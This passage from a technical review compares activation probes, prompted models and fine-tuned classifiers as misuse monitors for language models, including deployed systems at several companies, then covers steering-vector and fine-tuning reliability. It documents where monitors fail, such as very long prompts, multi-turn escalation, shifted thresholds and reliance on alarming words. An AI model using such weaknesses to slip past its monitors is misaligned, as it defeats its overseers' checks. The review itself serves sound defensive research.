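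The directions can also be too specific. One that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 when the text was translated into French. But on a grammar dataset with many wrong labels, a single autoencoder direction did better than logistic regression on the mislabeled sentences. It had only one weight to fit, so it had less opportunity to learn the errors.

Tillman and Mossing (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion with GPT-4o in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. Their probe used each autoencoder direction's highest activity anywhere in the text, and it beat a plain last-token probe at detecting harassment and violence. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that much of this advantage comes from reading all the tokens. On 60 of their datasets, an autoencoder probe of this type won 19.6 percent of the time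 against last-token methods, but only 8.7 percent when the comparison also included an attention probe. Tillman and Mossing did not test an attention probe.

### Asking the model before probing it

With very few labels, a better way to improve a probe is to change what the model computes before the probe reads its activations. Tillman and Mossing added a question after each text, such as whether it contains violence, and trained the probe on the activation at the end of the prompt. This prompted probe was the most data-efficient method overall, and its lead over an ordinary probe was widest with few positive examples. The question presumably makes the model combine the relevant evidence from the whole text into one activation, so the probe has less to learn.

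The improvement requires running the model again on every text. When there are many things to check, putting the question after the text reduces the computation, because the model can process the text once and then process only a short question for each check.

Comparing the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" needs no labels and was a strong baseline. Probes overtook it with enough training data and were far better at recognizing GPT-4o's wrong answers to obscure factual questions. Putting 1 to 32 labeled examples into the prompt did not help, and on harassment and violence it tended to make detection worse. So a few labels were more useful for training a probe than as examples in a prompt, at least for GPT-4o with these prompts.

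### When a fine-tuned classifier overtakes the probe

The most direct evidence comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who trained probes and fine-tuned classifiers to detect high-stakes messages, using different amounts of the same data. GPT-4o generated the roughly 8,000 training messages, which were designed partly so that high-stakes and low-stakes messages would be similar in tone and length. The six test sets came from other sources, including medical notes, chatbot conversations and social media posts. For fine-tuning, the researchers replaced a model's output layer with a new yes/no layer and trained all the weights.

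With the full training set, an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B averaged an AUC of 0.916. It beat fine-tuned models with 1 billion weights and a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, but a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B tended to score higher. On smaller training sets, the probes used data more efficiently than the fine-tuned 8B model and about as efficiently as a fine-tuned 1B model. The 8B model therefore seems to overtake the probe somewhere below 8,000 examples. The 1B model never overtook it.

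The probe had an advantage because it used activations from a much larger model. With Llama-3.1-8B's activations it averaged 0.887, so the crossover would probably come earlier if both detectors were built on that 8B model. The fine-tuned results also varied considerably between random seeds, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect that poor settings hurt the 12B model's performance. The distortion that Kumar and colleagues described may also have lowered performance, since fine-tuning started from a random output layer and the tests used text from new sources.

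At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes messages, compared with 55 percent for the best language-model classifier, a weakness that AUC does not show. But the attention probe needs only 16,384 operations per token, because the monitored model has already computed the activations, while a fine-tuned 8B model needs about 16 billion.

*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) compared classifiers trained on a model's activations with full fine-tuning of the same model, using an average of 5,700 labeled training examples. Each example was a complete record of an AI agent's requests, tool calls and results, and the task was to tell whether any step was unsafe. A classifier on the frozen model's activations did about as well as full fine-tuning. A linear probe had about a millionth as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning and took a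 sixth of the time to train. Applying the classifier to the fine-tuned model's activations improved results further, so the fine-tuned model's output did not capture all the useful information in its activations.

Equal performance at 5,700 examples is consistent with a crossover in the thousands, but a comparison at one dataset size can't establish it. Kumar and colleagues cite work on images in which the crossover came at about 30 examples per class.

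Neither figure applies to new kinds of data. When Jiao and Anderson left one benchmark out of training, the linear probe's average score on Qwen3-4B fell from 80.7 to 62.6, barely above the 61.1 of the strongest existing safety classifier. The score is the F1 averaged over the safe and unsafe classes. The probe therefore did poorly on the sixth benchmark even with thousands of labels from the other five.

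For some tasks, a probe on a frozen model has a clearly higher error floor than a probe combined with LoRA. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), detectors that combined the two beat linear probes at finding invented names and other entities. On long texts, LoRA raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.89 and recall at a 10 percent false-positive rate from 59 to 68 percent. In another setting, recall rose from 76 to 91 percent. These comparisons don't show how many labels LoRA needs to outperform a linear probe.

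Comparisons with ready-made classifiers are weaker evidence because the classifiers and probes were trained on different data. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), a small neural network using Llama-3.1-8B's activations had an F1 score of 82.7 on harmful replies, compared with 84.4 and 86.7 for two fine-tuned 7B classifiers. Tillman and Mossing also mention that a small moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best probes.

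### Adding labels from the target setting

A detector trained on synthetic text can learn the wrong cues. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues classified a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". Labeled examples from the setting where the detector will be used can correct such errors.

They took probes trained on the synthetic messages and continued training them on up to 256 labeled examples from the target datasets, half of them high-stakes. As few as 32 examples improved the AUC significantly, and with more examples, the probes outperformed Llama-3.3-70B using a carefully chosen prompt. Training on the synthetic data first always worked better than using the target examples alone. The benefit was very large with few target examples and remained at 256.

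The fine-tuned classifiers never received these target examples, so it is unknown whether they would have improved as much. Even so, a company with a few dozen real cases should first train a probe on synthetic data, then use the real cases to correct it.

Developers may also be able to combine the two kinds of detector. McKenzie and colleagues ran the probe on every message and the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B only on the 40 percent the probe was least certain about, then averaged the two scores. This matched the AUC of running the 8B model on every message. Even some classifiers that were worse than the probe improved its results when combined with it this way, because the two made different mistakes.

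## Reports from deployed monitors, where training data is plentiful

Companies that run large language models can get training data for misuse detectors without waiting for real cases of misuse. Anthropic had its models write thousands of harmful and harmless conversations. Reflection AI combined synthetic conversations with real ones and had a language model label them. Google DeepMind used attack prompts that security experts had collected and labeled, along with ordinary user traffic. The three companies have reported using this data to build detectors for requests about biological and other weapons or about hacking. All three chose probes, mainly because probes take so little compute to run.

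The companies could measure actual running costs, and performance at a scale that academic experiments rarely reach. But they tested their own systems, mostly on private data. None of them trained both a probe and a fine-tuned classifier at several dataset sizes, so their results can't show the size at which one method overtakes the other.

### Probes against retrained layers

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared linear probes with partly or fully retrained classifiers. They trained every detector on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. For partial retraining, they added a second copy of the guarded model's last layers and trained it to judge whether a prompt was harmful. The guarded model runs as usual, and both copies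 use the output of its earlier layers, so only the extra layers require more computation.

The roughly 6,500 harmful test prompts included 2,500 that people had written while attacking an earlier system. The main measure was the share of harmful prompts detected, averaged over false-positive rates from 0.1 to 10 percent on a logarithmic scale. The table gives each detector's extra compute as a percentage of the guarded model's own. The compute figures for the simple probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret.

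| Detector | Extra compute (%) | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1 | below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1 | between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3 | about the same as the moving average |
| Last layer retrained | 4.25 | about the same as a separate classifier costing 25% |
| Whole model retrained | 100 | slightly better than retraining the last layers |

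The first two probes have identical weights, but the second scores each token separately, keeps a running average in which the newest token counts for half, and takes the highest value the average reaches. That change alone, with no new labels, raised the probe's performance from below that of the smallest classifier to above that of one with a 2 percent compute overhead.

The added question works like the prompted probe of Tillman and Mossing. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that a 29-token question of this kind consistently improved the detection of malicious inputs, even on benchmarks that were not in the probe's training data.

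Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. The partly retrained models fit the training data much worse than smaller, fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that features from a larger model generalize better. But fully retraining the large model still gave slightly better results on the new prompts, so the reversal that Kumar and colleagues found in image classifiers did not appear here. With 70,000 labels, full retraining gave the best detector, but retraining a single layer came close with a small fraction of the compute.

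### A probe that reads every layer

Anthropic's next system monitored the model's replies as well as the requests. For it, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a probe that reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They joined each token's activations from every layer into one long list $h_t$ and averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(w \cdot h_{t-k} + b\right)$$

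Smoothing the probe's scores over a 16-token window keeps a single odd token from triggering an alarm. In deployment, a moving average replaces the window because it requires storing only one number.

The labels cause another difficulty. Each label $y$ covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for scoring that beginning as harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore weighted the usual classification loss $\ell$ at each token by the probe's own score:

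$$\text{loss} = \sum_t a_t\,\ell(y, z_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Suppose the probe gives the beginning of a harmful exchange a score of −3 and a later passage +3. Each token in the later passage then counts $e^6 \approx 400$ times as much as one at the beginning, so the beginning hardly affects training. In a harmless exchange, the same weights fall mostly on the highest-scoring tokens, any of which could cause a false alarm and cut off the rest of the reply.

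They compared the probe with two fine-tuned classifiers, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other on an internal model about a third of its size. They set each detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Then they tested the detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain dangerous information. About 1.4 percent of the attempts succeeded against the probe, which did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku. Removing the smoothing, the weighting or some of the layers made the probe worse.

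The three detectors had unequal resources. The probe read the activations of a model larger than either classifier. Its labels came from another classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, though the original labels worked about as well. It used only about a quarter of the training data, and more examples did not improve it. The probe had apparently reached its error floor, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't give the size of the dataset, so readers can't tell how many labels that took. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, which doesn't show up when the threshold is set on general conversation.

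Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two fine-tuned classifiers. The probe's ranking of the exchanges agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, so the probe and the Haiku classifier shared fewer mistakes. The measured improvement is slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the averaging weights on the test set.

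### What a second stage costs

Even a probe that reads every layer adds very little computation. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, an all-layer probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or $2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 = 376{,}832$ operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about two operations per weight, or 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

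A company can therefore run a probe on everything and, as McKenzie and colleagues did, use the classifier only for doubtful cases. If the first stage costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $f$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

Anthropic's first two-stage system used a small fine-tuned classifier as the first stage. This classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second stage and passed about 10 percent of the traffic on to it. The total was $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times the cost of running the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77 percent of that total. Using a probe as the first stage reduces that stage's cost to practically zero. The probe passed on 5.5 percent of the traffic, which reduced the total to 0.055, about an eighth of the previous cost.

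Anthropic tested this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Out of every million queries, the probe sent about 55,000 to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, and the system flagged about 500 for refusal. The system scored the 55,000 by averaging the two outputs, with a weight of 55 percent on the probe and 45 percent on the classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four generations of the system. The last column shows how many serious weaknesses paid testers found per million attempts.

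| System | Relative compute | Refused traffic (%) | Weaknesses per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 0.073 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038 | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 | 5.1 |

Compute fell by a factor of about 40 between the second system and the last. Only part of this drop came from using stages, because a newer classifier model and faster software had already cut the second stage's compute to about a third. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1 percent extra compute, compared with 23.7 percent for the first generation.

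The evidence that the final system is harder to get past is much weaker than the evidence on cost. Testers found one serious weakness in it in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be chance. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the previous one.

### Long texts and other shifts

Google DeepMind had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts of up to about a million tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 3,175 prompts, nearly all short. They used about 8,800 other labeled prompts, most of their labeled data, to set thresholds and to choose the best of 100 training runs for each probe design.

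The test sets differed from the training data in several ways, of which text length hurt simple probes the most. The table shows errors in percent. The overall error is an average over nine test sets, with false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
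| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.38 |
| Attention within 10-token windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.04 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 2.21 |

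Averaging the probe's scores fails because a harmful request of 200 tokens makes up only 0.02 percent of a million-token prompt and barely changes the average. Taking the highest moving average avoids this, but it gives a long harmless text about a million chances to produce a high score.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines both ideas. A small neural network first transforms each activation into a shorter list $y_j$. The probe then computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and takes the highest one:

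$$\text{score} = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

The actual probe has ten such sets of $q$ and $v$. Training an attention probe on long texts cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory, and that probe did only slightly better. The improved design replaced long training texts, which were expensive to process rather than to label.

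The design didn't help as much with conversations that became harmful over several turns. The windowed probe missed 26 percent of them, and prompted Flash missed 14 percent. The training set contained only 41 such conversations, so the kind of poor coverage Checkervarty described may be the reason.

The results probably exaggerate the weakness of linear probes. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public datasets with similar training and test texts. Their linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression reached about 0.95 on the same data. They attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes.

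Whether probes outperform prompted models depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the prompted models, but in their main results both Flash and Pro have a lower overall error than any probe. When they counted missed attacks only a fifth as much, the windowed probe had an error of 0.88, lower than Pro's 0.94 and Flash's 1.32. A probe's threshold can be adjusted to the new weights, whereas the prompted models gave only yes-or-no answers.

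In Google's two-stage design, a probe clears prompts that score below one threshold, flags those that score above another, and passes the rest to a prompted model. With Flash as the prompted model, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which by the cost formula means that Flash judged about 2 percent of prompts. The error was lowest when Flash judged about 8 percent, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the evidence is again stronger for savings than for greater accuracy. The findings guided the design of the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

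### From ten labels to a million

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), Reflection AI measured how a probe improves with far more data. A language model split about 52,000 conversations between users and AI agents into separate requests, actions and explanations. It then labeled more than a million of these passages by working through a series of questions about the company's cyber policy, and left doubtful ones unlabeled.

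Two types of probe were trained on 10 to about a million passages. One scored each token separately with a small neural network. The other, a recurrent probe, also carried a running summary of the earlier text. The two performed similarly with 10,000 passages, but the recurrent probe gained more from additional data, and detection was still improving at a million.

Anthropic's linear probe had stopped improving after training on a quarter of its data. The recurrent probe has about 350,000 trained parameters and can combine evidence across a conversation, so its error floor may be lower. The kind of label could also matter. When Alfano and colleagues gave each conversation a single label instead of labeling passages, the probe got better at recognizing harmful conversations but worse at finding the harmful part. Developers have generally moved toward larger probes. Google and OpenAI also put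 a small network before their attention step.

The recurrent probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages and a prompted language model, Kimi K3, caught 72.7 percent, with thresholds set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation conversations. The probe was trained on a million labels that followed the company's policy, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt describing that policy. The study didn't fine-tune any classifiers, so it doesn't show whether probes detect misuse better than fine-tuned classifiers do.

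On short, isolated requests from a public benchmark, the prompted models did better than the probe at low false-positive rates, so a company that trains a probe on long agent conversations should test it separately on single questions. The prompted models also flagged at most 0.09 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.56 percent for the probe, although they judged whole sessions while the probe checked every token.

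Alfano and colleagues also measured how much the probe slowed their company's own model, Beam, on four graphics processors. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the rate of text output by 4.8 percent and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth processor cut the loss in output to 0.6 percent, but output per processor then fell by about 20 percent. A probe can thus slow a system considerably more than its number of operations suggests, because the system has to move activations and hold back each token until its score arrives.

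## Reliability tests: whether each method keeps working on new inputs and new models

A method with a good average score can still fail on particular inputs, or stop working when a developer updates the model. To look for these failures, researchers have checked steering vectors one input at a time, repeated fine-tuning with different random seeds, and tried probes on new datasets and new versions of a model. They rarely run the same test on each method, so the results are more useful for learning how each method fails than for ranking the methods by reliability.

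### Steering that works in reverse

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built difference-of-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a personality trait or an opinion. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question and strength, they subtracted the score of the other answer from the score of the answer showing the behavior. A question's steerability is the slope of this difference against steering strength. A negative slope means the vector made the behavior less likely.

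Steerability varied widely between behaviors and between questions about the same behavior. For several behaviors, the slope was negative on almost half the questions.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training questions so that the answer showing the behavior was "A" as often as "B". The vector for one behavior still worked better when that answer was "A", and the vector for another worked better when it was "B". Balancing the data can't remove this bias because the model responds more strongly to the same vector in one format than in the other.

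They also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Vectors computed without these instructions usually still worked on the new prompts, though less well on average. The vectors carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is a drawback because people mostly use steering to produce behavior that a model doesn't normally show.

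### Predicting which behaviors will respond

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why some behaviors respond to steering much better than others. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, using 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 other questions to test it. Steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of all questions, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 percent depending on the behavior.

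Two measurements on the training pairs predicted success. One is how well the pairs agree on a direction. If $\delta_i$ is the activation difference within pair $i$ and $d$ is the average of these differences, the agreement is the average cosine between them:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\delta_i \cdot d}{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The other is how well the vector separates the two classes. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average positions of the positive and negative activations along $d$, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ their standard deviations. The separation is

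$$s = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

For bell-shaped classes with equal spread, a separation of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76 and a separation of 2 to an AUC of 0.92. Behaviors with high agreement and high separation had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Anyone with contrastive pairs can calculate agreement and separation before steering, without more labels. But these measures don't guarantee success. Even on the six most steerable datasets, 9.5 to 22.5 percent of questions moved the wrong way, depending on how the training prompts were worded.

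Braun's (2025) master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also fitted a logistic classifier to each dataset. The classifiers separated the two classes with minimal overlap, even for behaviors that steering hardly changed. This is weak evidence that the model represents those behaviors clearly, because Braun measured the separation on the same activations used to fit each classifier. Each classifier had 4,096 weights and only 1,000 activations to separate. With so many more weights than activations, a perfect boundary almost always exists, whatever the labels mean.

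### Why more pairs don't help without a shared direction

For a small push, the effect of steering on question $x$ is approximately

$$\Delta m(x) \approx \alpha\; g(x)\cdot d$$

where $m$ is the gap between the two answers' scores and $g(x)$ is the direction in which that gap grows fastest. The question moves the wrong way if $g(x)\cdot d$ is negative. Adding pairs brings $d$ closer to the average over all possible pairs, but $g(x)$ stays the same. The share of questions that move the wrong way therefore levels off, and it levels off at zero only if the vector suits every question.

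In an invented example, the behavior corresponds to the direction $u$ on 70 percent of questions and to $-u$ on the other 30 percent. The average difference is $0.7u - 0.3u = 0.4u$. With unlimited data, the vector would point exactly along $u$ but still push the model the wrong way on 30 percent of questions. This problem could have been detected from the start, because the agreement score would be only 0.4.

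Up to about 100 pairs, more labels make a steering vector more dependable. In the thesis, Braun drew random subsets from a set of 500 pairs and compared their vectors with the vector from all 500. For most behaviors, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly inflated because each subset was part of the set it was compared with. In the theory section's example, 100 examples per class gave a cosine of only 0.74, but that example had no pairing to cancel the noise. With only 5 to 30 pairs, the vectors varied so much that Braun and colleagues could not meaningfully compare different ways of writing the prompts.

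Changing the prompts provides stronger evidence that a precisely estimated vector can still steer unreliably. Braun and colleagues built the pairs in seven ways, adding instructions to show or avoid the behavior, five solved examples, or the answer itself. With an instruction and no answer, vectors from 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector for most behaviors. Yet no prompt type was clearly more reliable than the others, and each shifted the model the wrong way on between 29 and 43 percent of questions. Cosines between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors.

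These experiments used one model, one layer and one kind of vector, so they don't prove that the failing behaviors have no usable direction. In AxBench, a vector trained on responses steered much better than a difference of means from the same examples. A trained vector, or a method that adjusts the steering to each input, might work for some behaviors where a difference of means fails. Adding more pairs to the same average would probably not help.

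### Other models and free-form text

Tan and colleagues found that largely the same behaviors were easy to steer in both of their models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) gives less reason to expect such consistency. It tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. The methods it tested included function vectors and task vectors, but not differences of means. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that contain solved examples of a task. A task vector is the activation from such a prompt, and it replaces the model's own activation. Either should let the model do the task without examples in its prompt.

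The tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. The table shows how often a vector recovered a given share of the accuracy the same model reached with five solved examples in its prompt.

| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

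Even the better figures are optimistic. Da Silva and colleagues tried eight strengths and eight numbers of attention heads at every layer, which makes 2,048 combinations in a 32-layer model. They scored each combination on 50 word pairs and reported the best, so some of the reported scores were probably high by chance. The best layer and strength also differed between models, so users can't simply copy the settings from a published result.

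DoLa adjusts a model's word probabilities by comparing the final layer with an earlier one. It made Llama 1 and Pythia more truthful on a standard test, but it did little for most other models and slightly harmed some.

Difference-of-means vectors did better on free-form text. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) tested them on 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. With 100 contrastive pairs per vector, steering could control topic, sentiment and readability on all three kinds of text. Toxicity hardly changed until the steering was so strong that the text was breaking down, probably because the models' safety training counteracted the steering.

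The smallest Llama model's news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt asking for an optimistic summary raised it to 0.27, steering at strength 1 raised it to 0.20, and steering at strength 2 raised it to 0.79. With stronger steering, the models began to invent facts that fit the requested sentiment, and at still higher strengths they repeated the same words. Text quality fell substantially in every model at strengths above 2, though it fell less in larger models.

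Prompting barely affected quality, and on larger models it controlled the text as well as steering did. Moderate steering combined with a prompt gave the best balance of control and quality. These results fit the earlier evidence that a fixed vector suits a general tone. But they are averages over many summaries, so some summaries may have moved in the wrong direction, as many of the multiple-choice questions did.

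### Random seeds in fine-tuning

Two fine-tuning runs on the same data can produce quite different models if their random seeds differ. The seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters, such as LoRA's matrix $A$. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained open models to reason in Greek. They ran one LoRA configuration three times on the same 59,107 examples, changing only the seed.

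| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The difference of 7.7 points was larger than the effect of any tested change to the data or the training recipe. The models always output their most probable next token, so sampling did not cause any of the variation. The skill they were trained for was stable, since all three models reasoned in Greek.

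A model can score low without having lost an ability. In one configuration, changing the seed lowered the share of true statements that the model labeled true from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, while its results on false and undecidable statements stayed the same. The model answered "unknown" where it had previously answered "true".

The number of runs needed for a fair comparison grows quickly as the difference gets smaller. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation $\sigma$, detecting a true difference $\Delta$ with 90 percent probability at the usual 5 percent significance level takes about

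$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs per method. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated $\sigma$ at 4.4 points, so a difference of 6.3 points requires about 11 runs and one of 3.2 points about 40. An estimate from three runs is itself rough, and variation is sometimes much smaller, as in the 10-completion experiments of Hsu and colleagues.

Safety scores also vary between fine-tuning runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on two ordinary instruction datasets of 14,624 examples, with five random seeds for each combination, then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model complied with 73 percent of the requests under one seed and 82 percent under another. Part of that gap came from random sampling of the answers, which also made repeated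 tests of a single model give different scores.

### Small datasets and learning rates

Dodge and colleagues (2020) and Mosbach and colleagues (2021) found that the random seed affects the results of fine-tuning BERT, an early language model for classification. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model of the same type, on 13 tasks with five seeds each. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds ranged from 0.07 points on the most stable task to 18.2 points on the least stable, a small dataset on whether one text implies another.

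On that dataset, accuracy averaged 69.6 percent. Three successful runs at 84 percent and two complete failures at 48 percent would give almost exactly that average and spread. Accuracy averaged 84.0 percent on the same task in a second benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used. So the instability probably came from occasional failed runs and could perhaps be avoided with other settings.

More data reduced the variation only weakly. Across tasks, the correlation between training set size and standard deviation was −0.25, and one of the larger datasets had a standard deviation of 12.2 points. Fine-tuning can also be unpredictable on individual inputs, as steering is, even when accuracy is stable. On a test of word meanings, accuracy varied by about 3 points between seeds, but any two models disagreed on 21 percent of the answers.

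The learning rate can matter as much as the seed. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports LoRA's average accuracy on Llama 2 7B at six learning rates. Accuracy was 66.2 percent at a rate of 0.00005, 77.6 percent near 0.0002 and 61.1 percent at 0.0005. The 16.5-point drop between the last two rates is larger than most of the gaps between LoRA and steering in earlier sections. The paper's own variant, which adapts the rate for separate parts of the update, stayed between 73.3 and 81.0 percent.

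Other variants of LoRA have not consistently solved the problem. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), only one variant clearly exceeded ordinary LoRA's best score on a language benchmark. Some did well at low learning rates but got worse at higher ones. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) cites similar evidence that ordinary LoRA matches or beats most variants once its learning rate is tuned. Comparing methods at only one learning rate can therefore rank them wrongly, including when LoRA is compared with steering.

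Tuning the learning rate is difficult with small datasets because it requires labels. With 50 validation examples, the score has a standard error of about 6 points, which is precise enough to reject a learning rate that lowers the score by 16 points, but not to choose between two good ones. With 10 examples, the standard error is 13 points, and even a very bad learning rate may look acceptable. Someone with ten labels is better off using a published default, such as Thinking Machines' tenfold rule.

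### Probes on successor models

The random seed hardly affects a logistic probe, because fitting the probe is a convex problem. A probe is most likely to fail when it is applied to new kinds of text or when the underlying model changes.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The training data was XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmless requests containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, with harmful counterparts, such as how to kill a person. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat version of the same base model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning that base model on 800,000 examples.

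The probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on kinds of prompt absent from their training data, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, an independent set of prompts. Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

A rotation of this size weakens an old probe only modestly. If the classes are round clouds and the direction turns by an angle $\theta$, the probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation $s$ between them. At 35 degrees, it keeps 82 percent, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.85. The probes on the reasoning models kept between 88 and 98 percent. A probe responds only to movement along its own weight vector, so part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect its output. The sideways part of a rotated steering vector could do more harm, as noise in a vector does. Sinii and colleagues provide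 the closest evidence on reuse: their reward-trained vectors also worked in other models of the same family.

Thresholds carried over much less well than rankings. At their default thresholds, the probes flagged 59 to 81 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench and at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. On the DeepSeek successors, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent of these harmless prompts, although the AUC barely changed.

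Tsatsos also set a threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The same threshold caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Overfitting may explain part of the drop, because a probe with thousands of weights and 450 training prompts tends to give those prompts more extreme scores than new ones. A company needs labeled examples from its own traffic to set the threshold, even if it can reuse the probe.

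The probes were partly detecting alarming language. On XSTest, they reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a classifier that used only the text's characters. On OR-Bench, the probes reached 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64, so for one model the activations added almost nothing.

### Monitors that go stale

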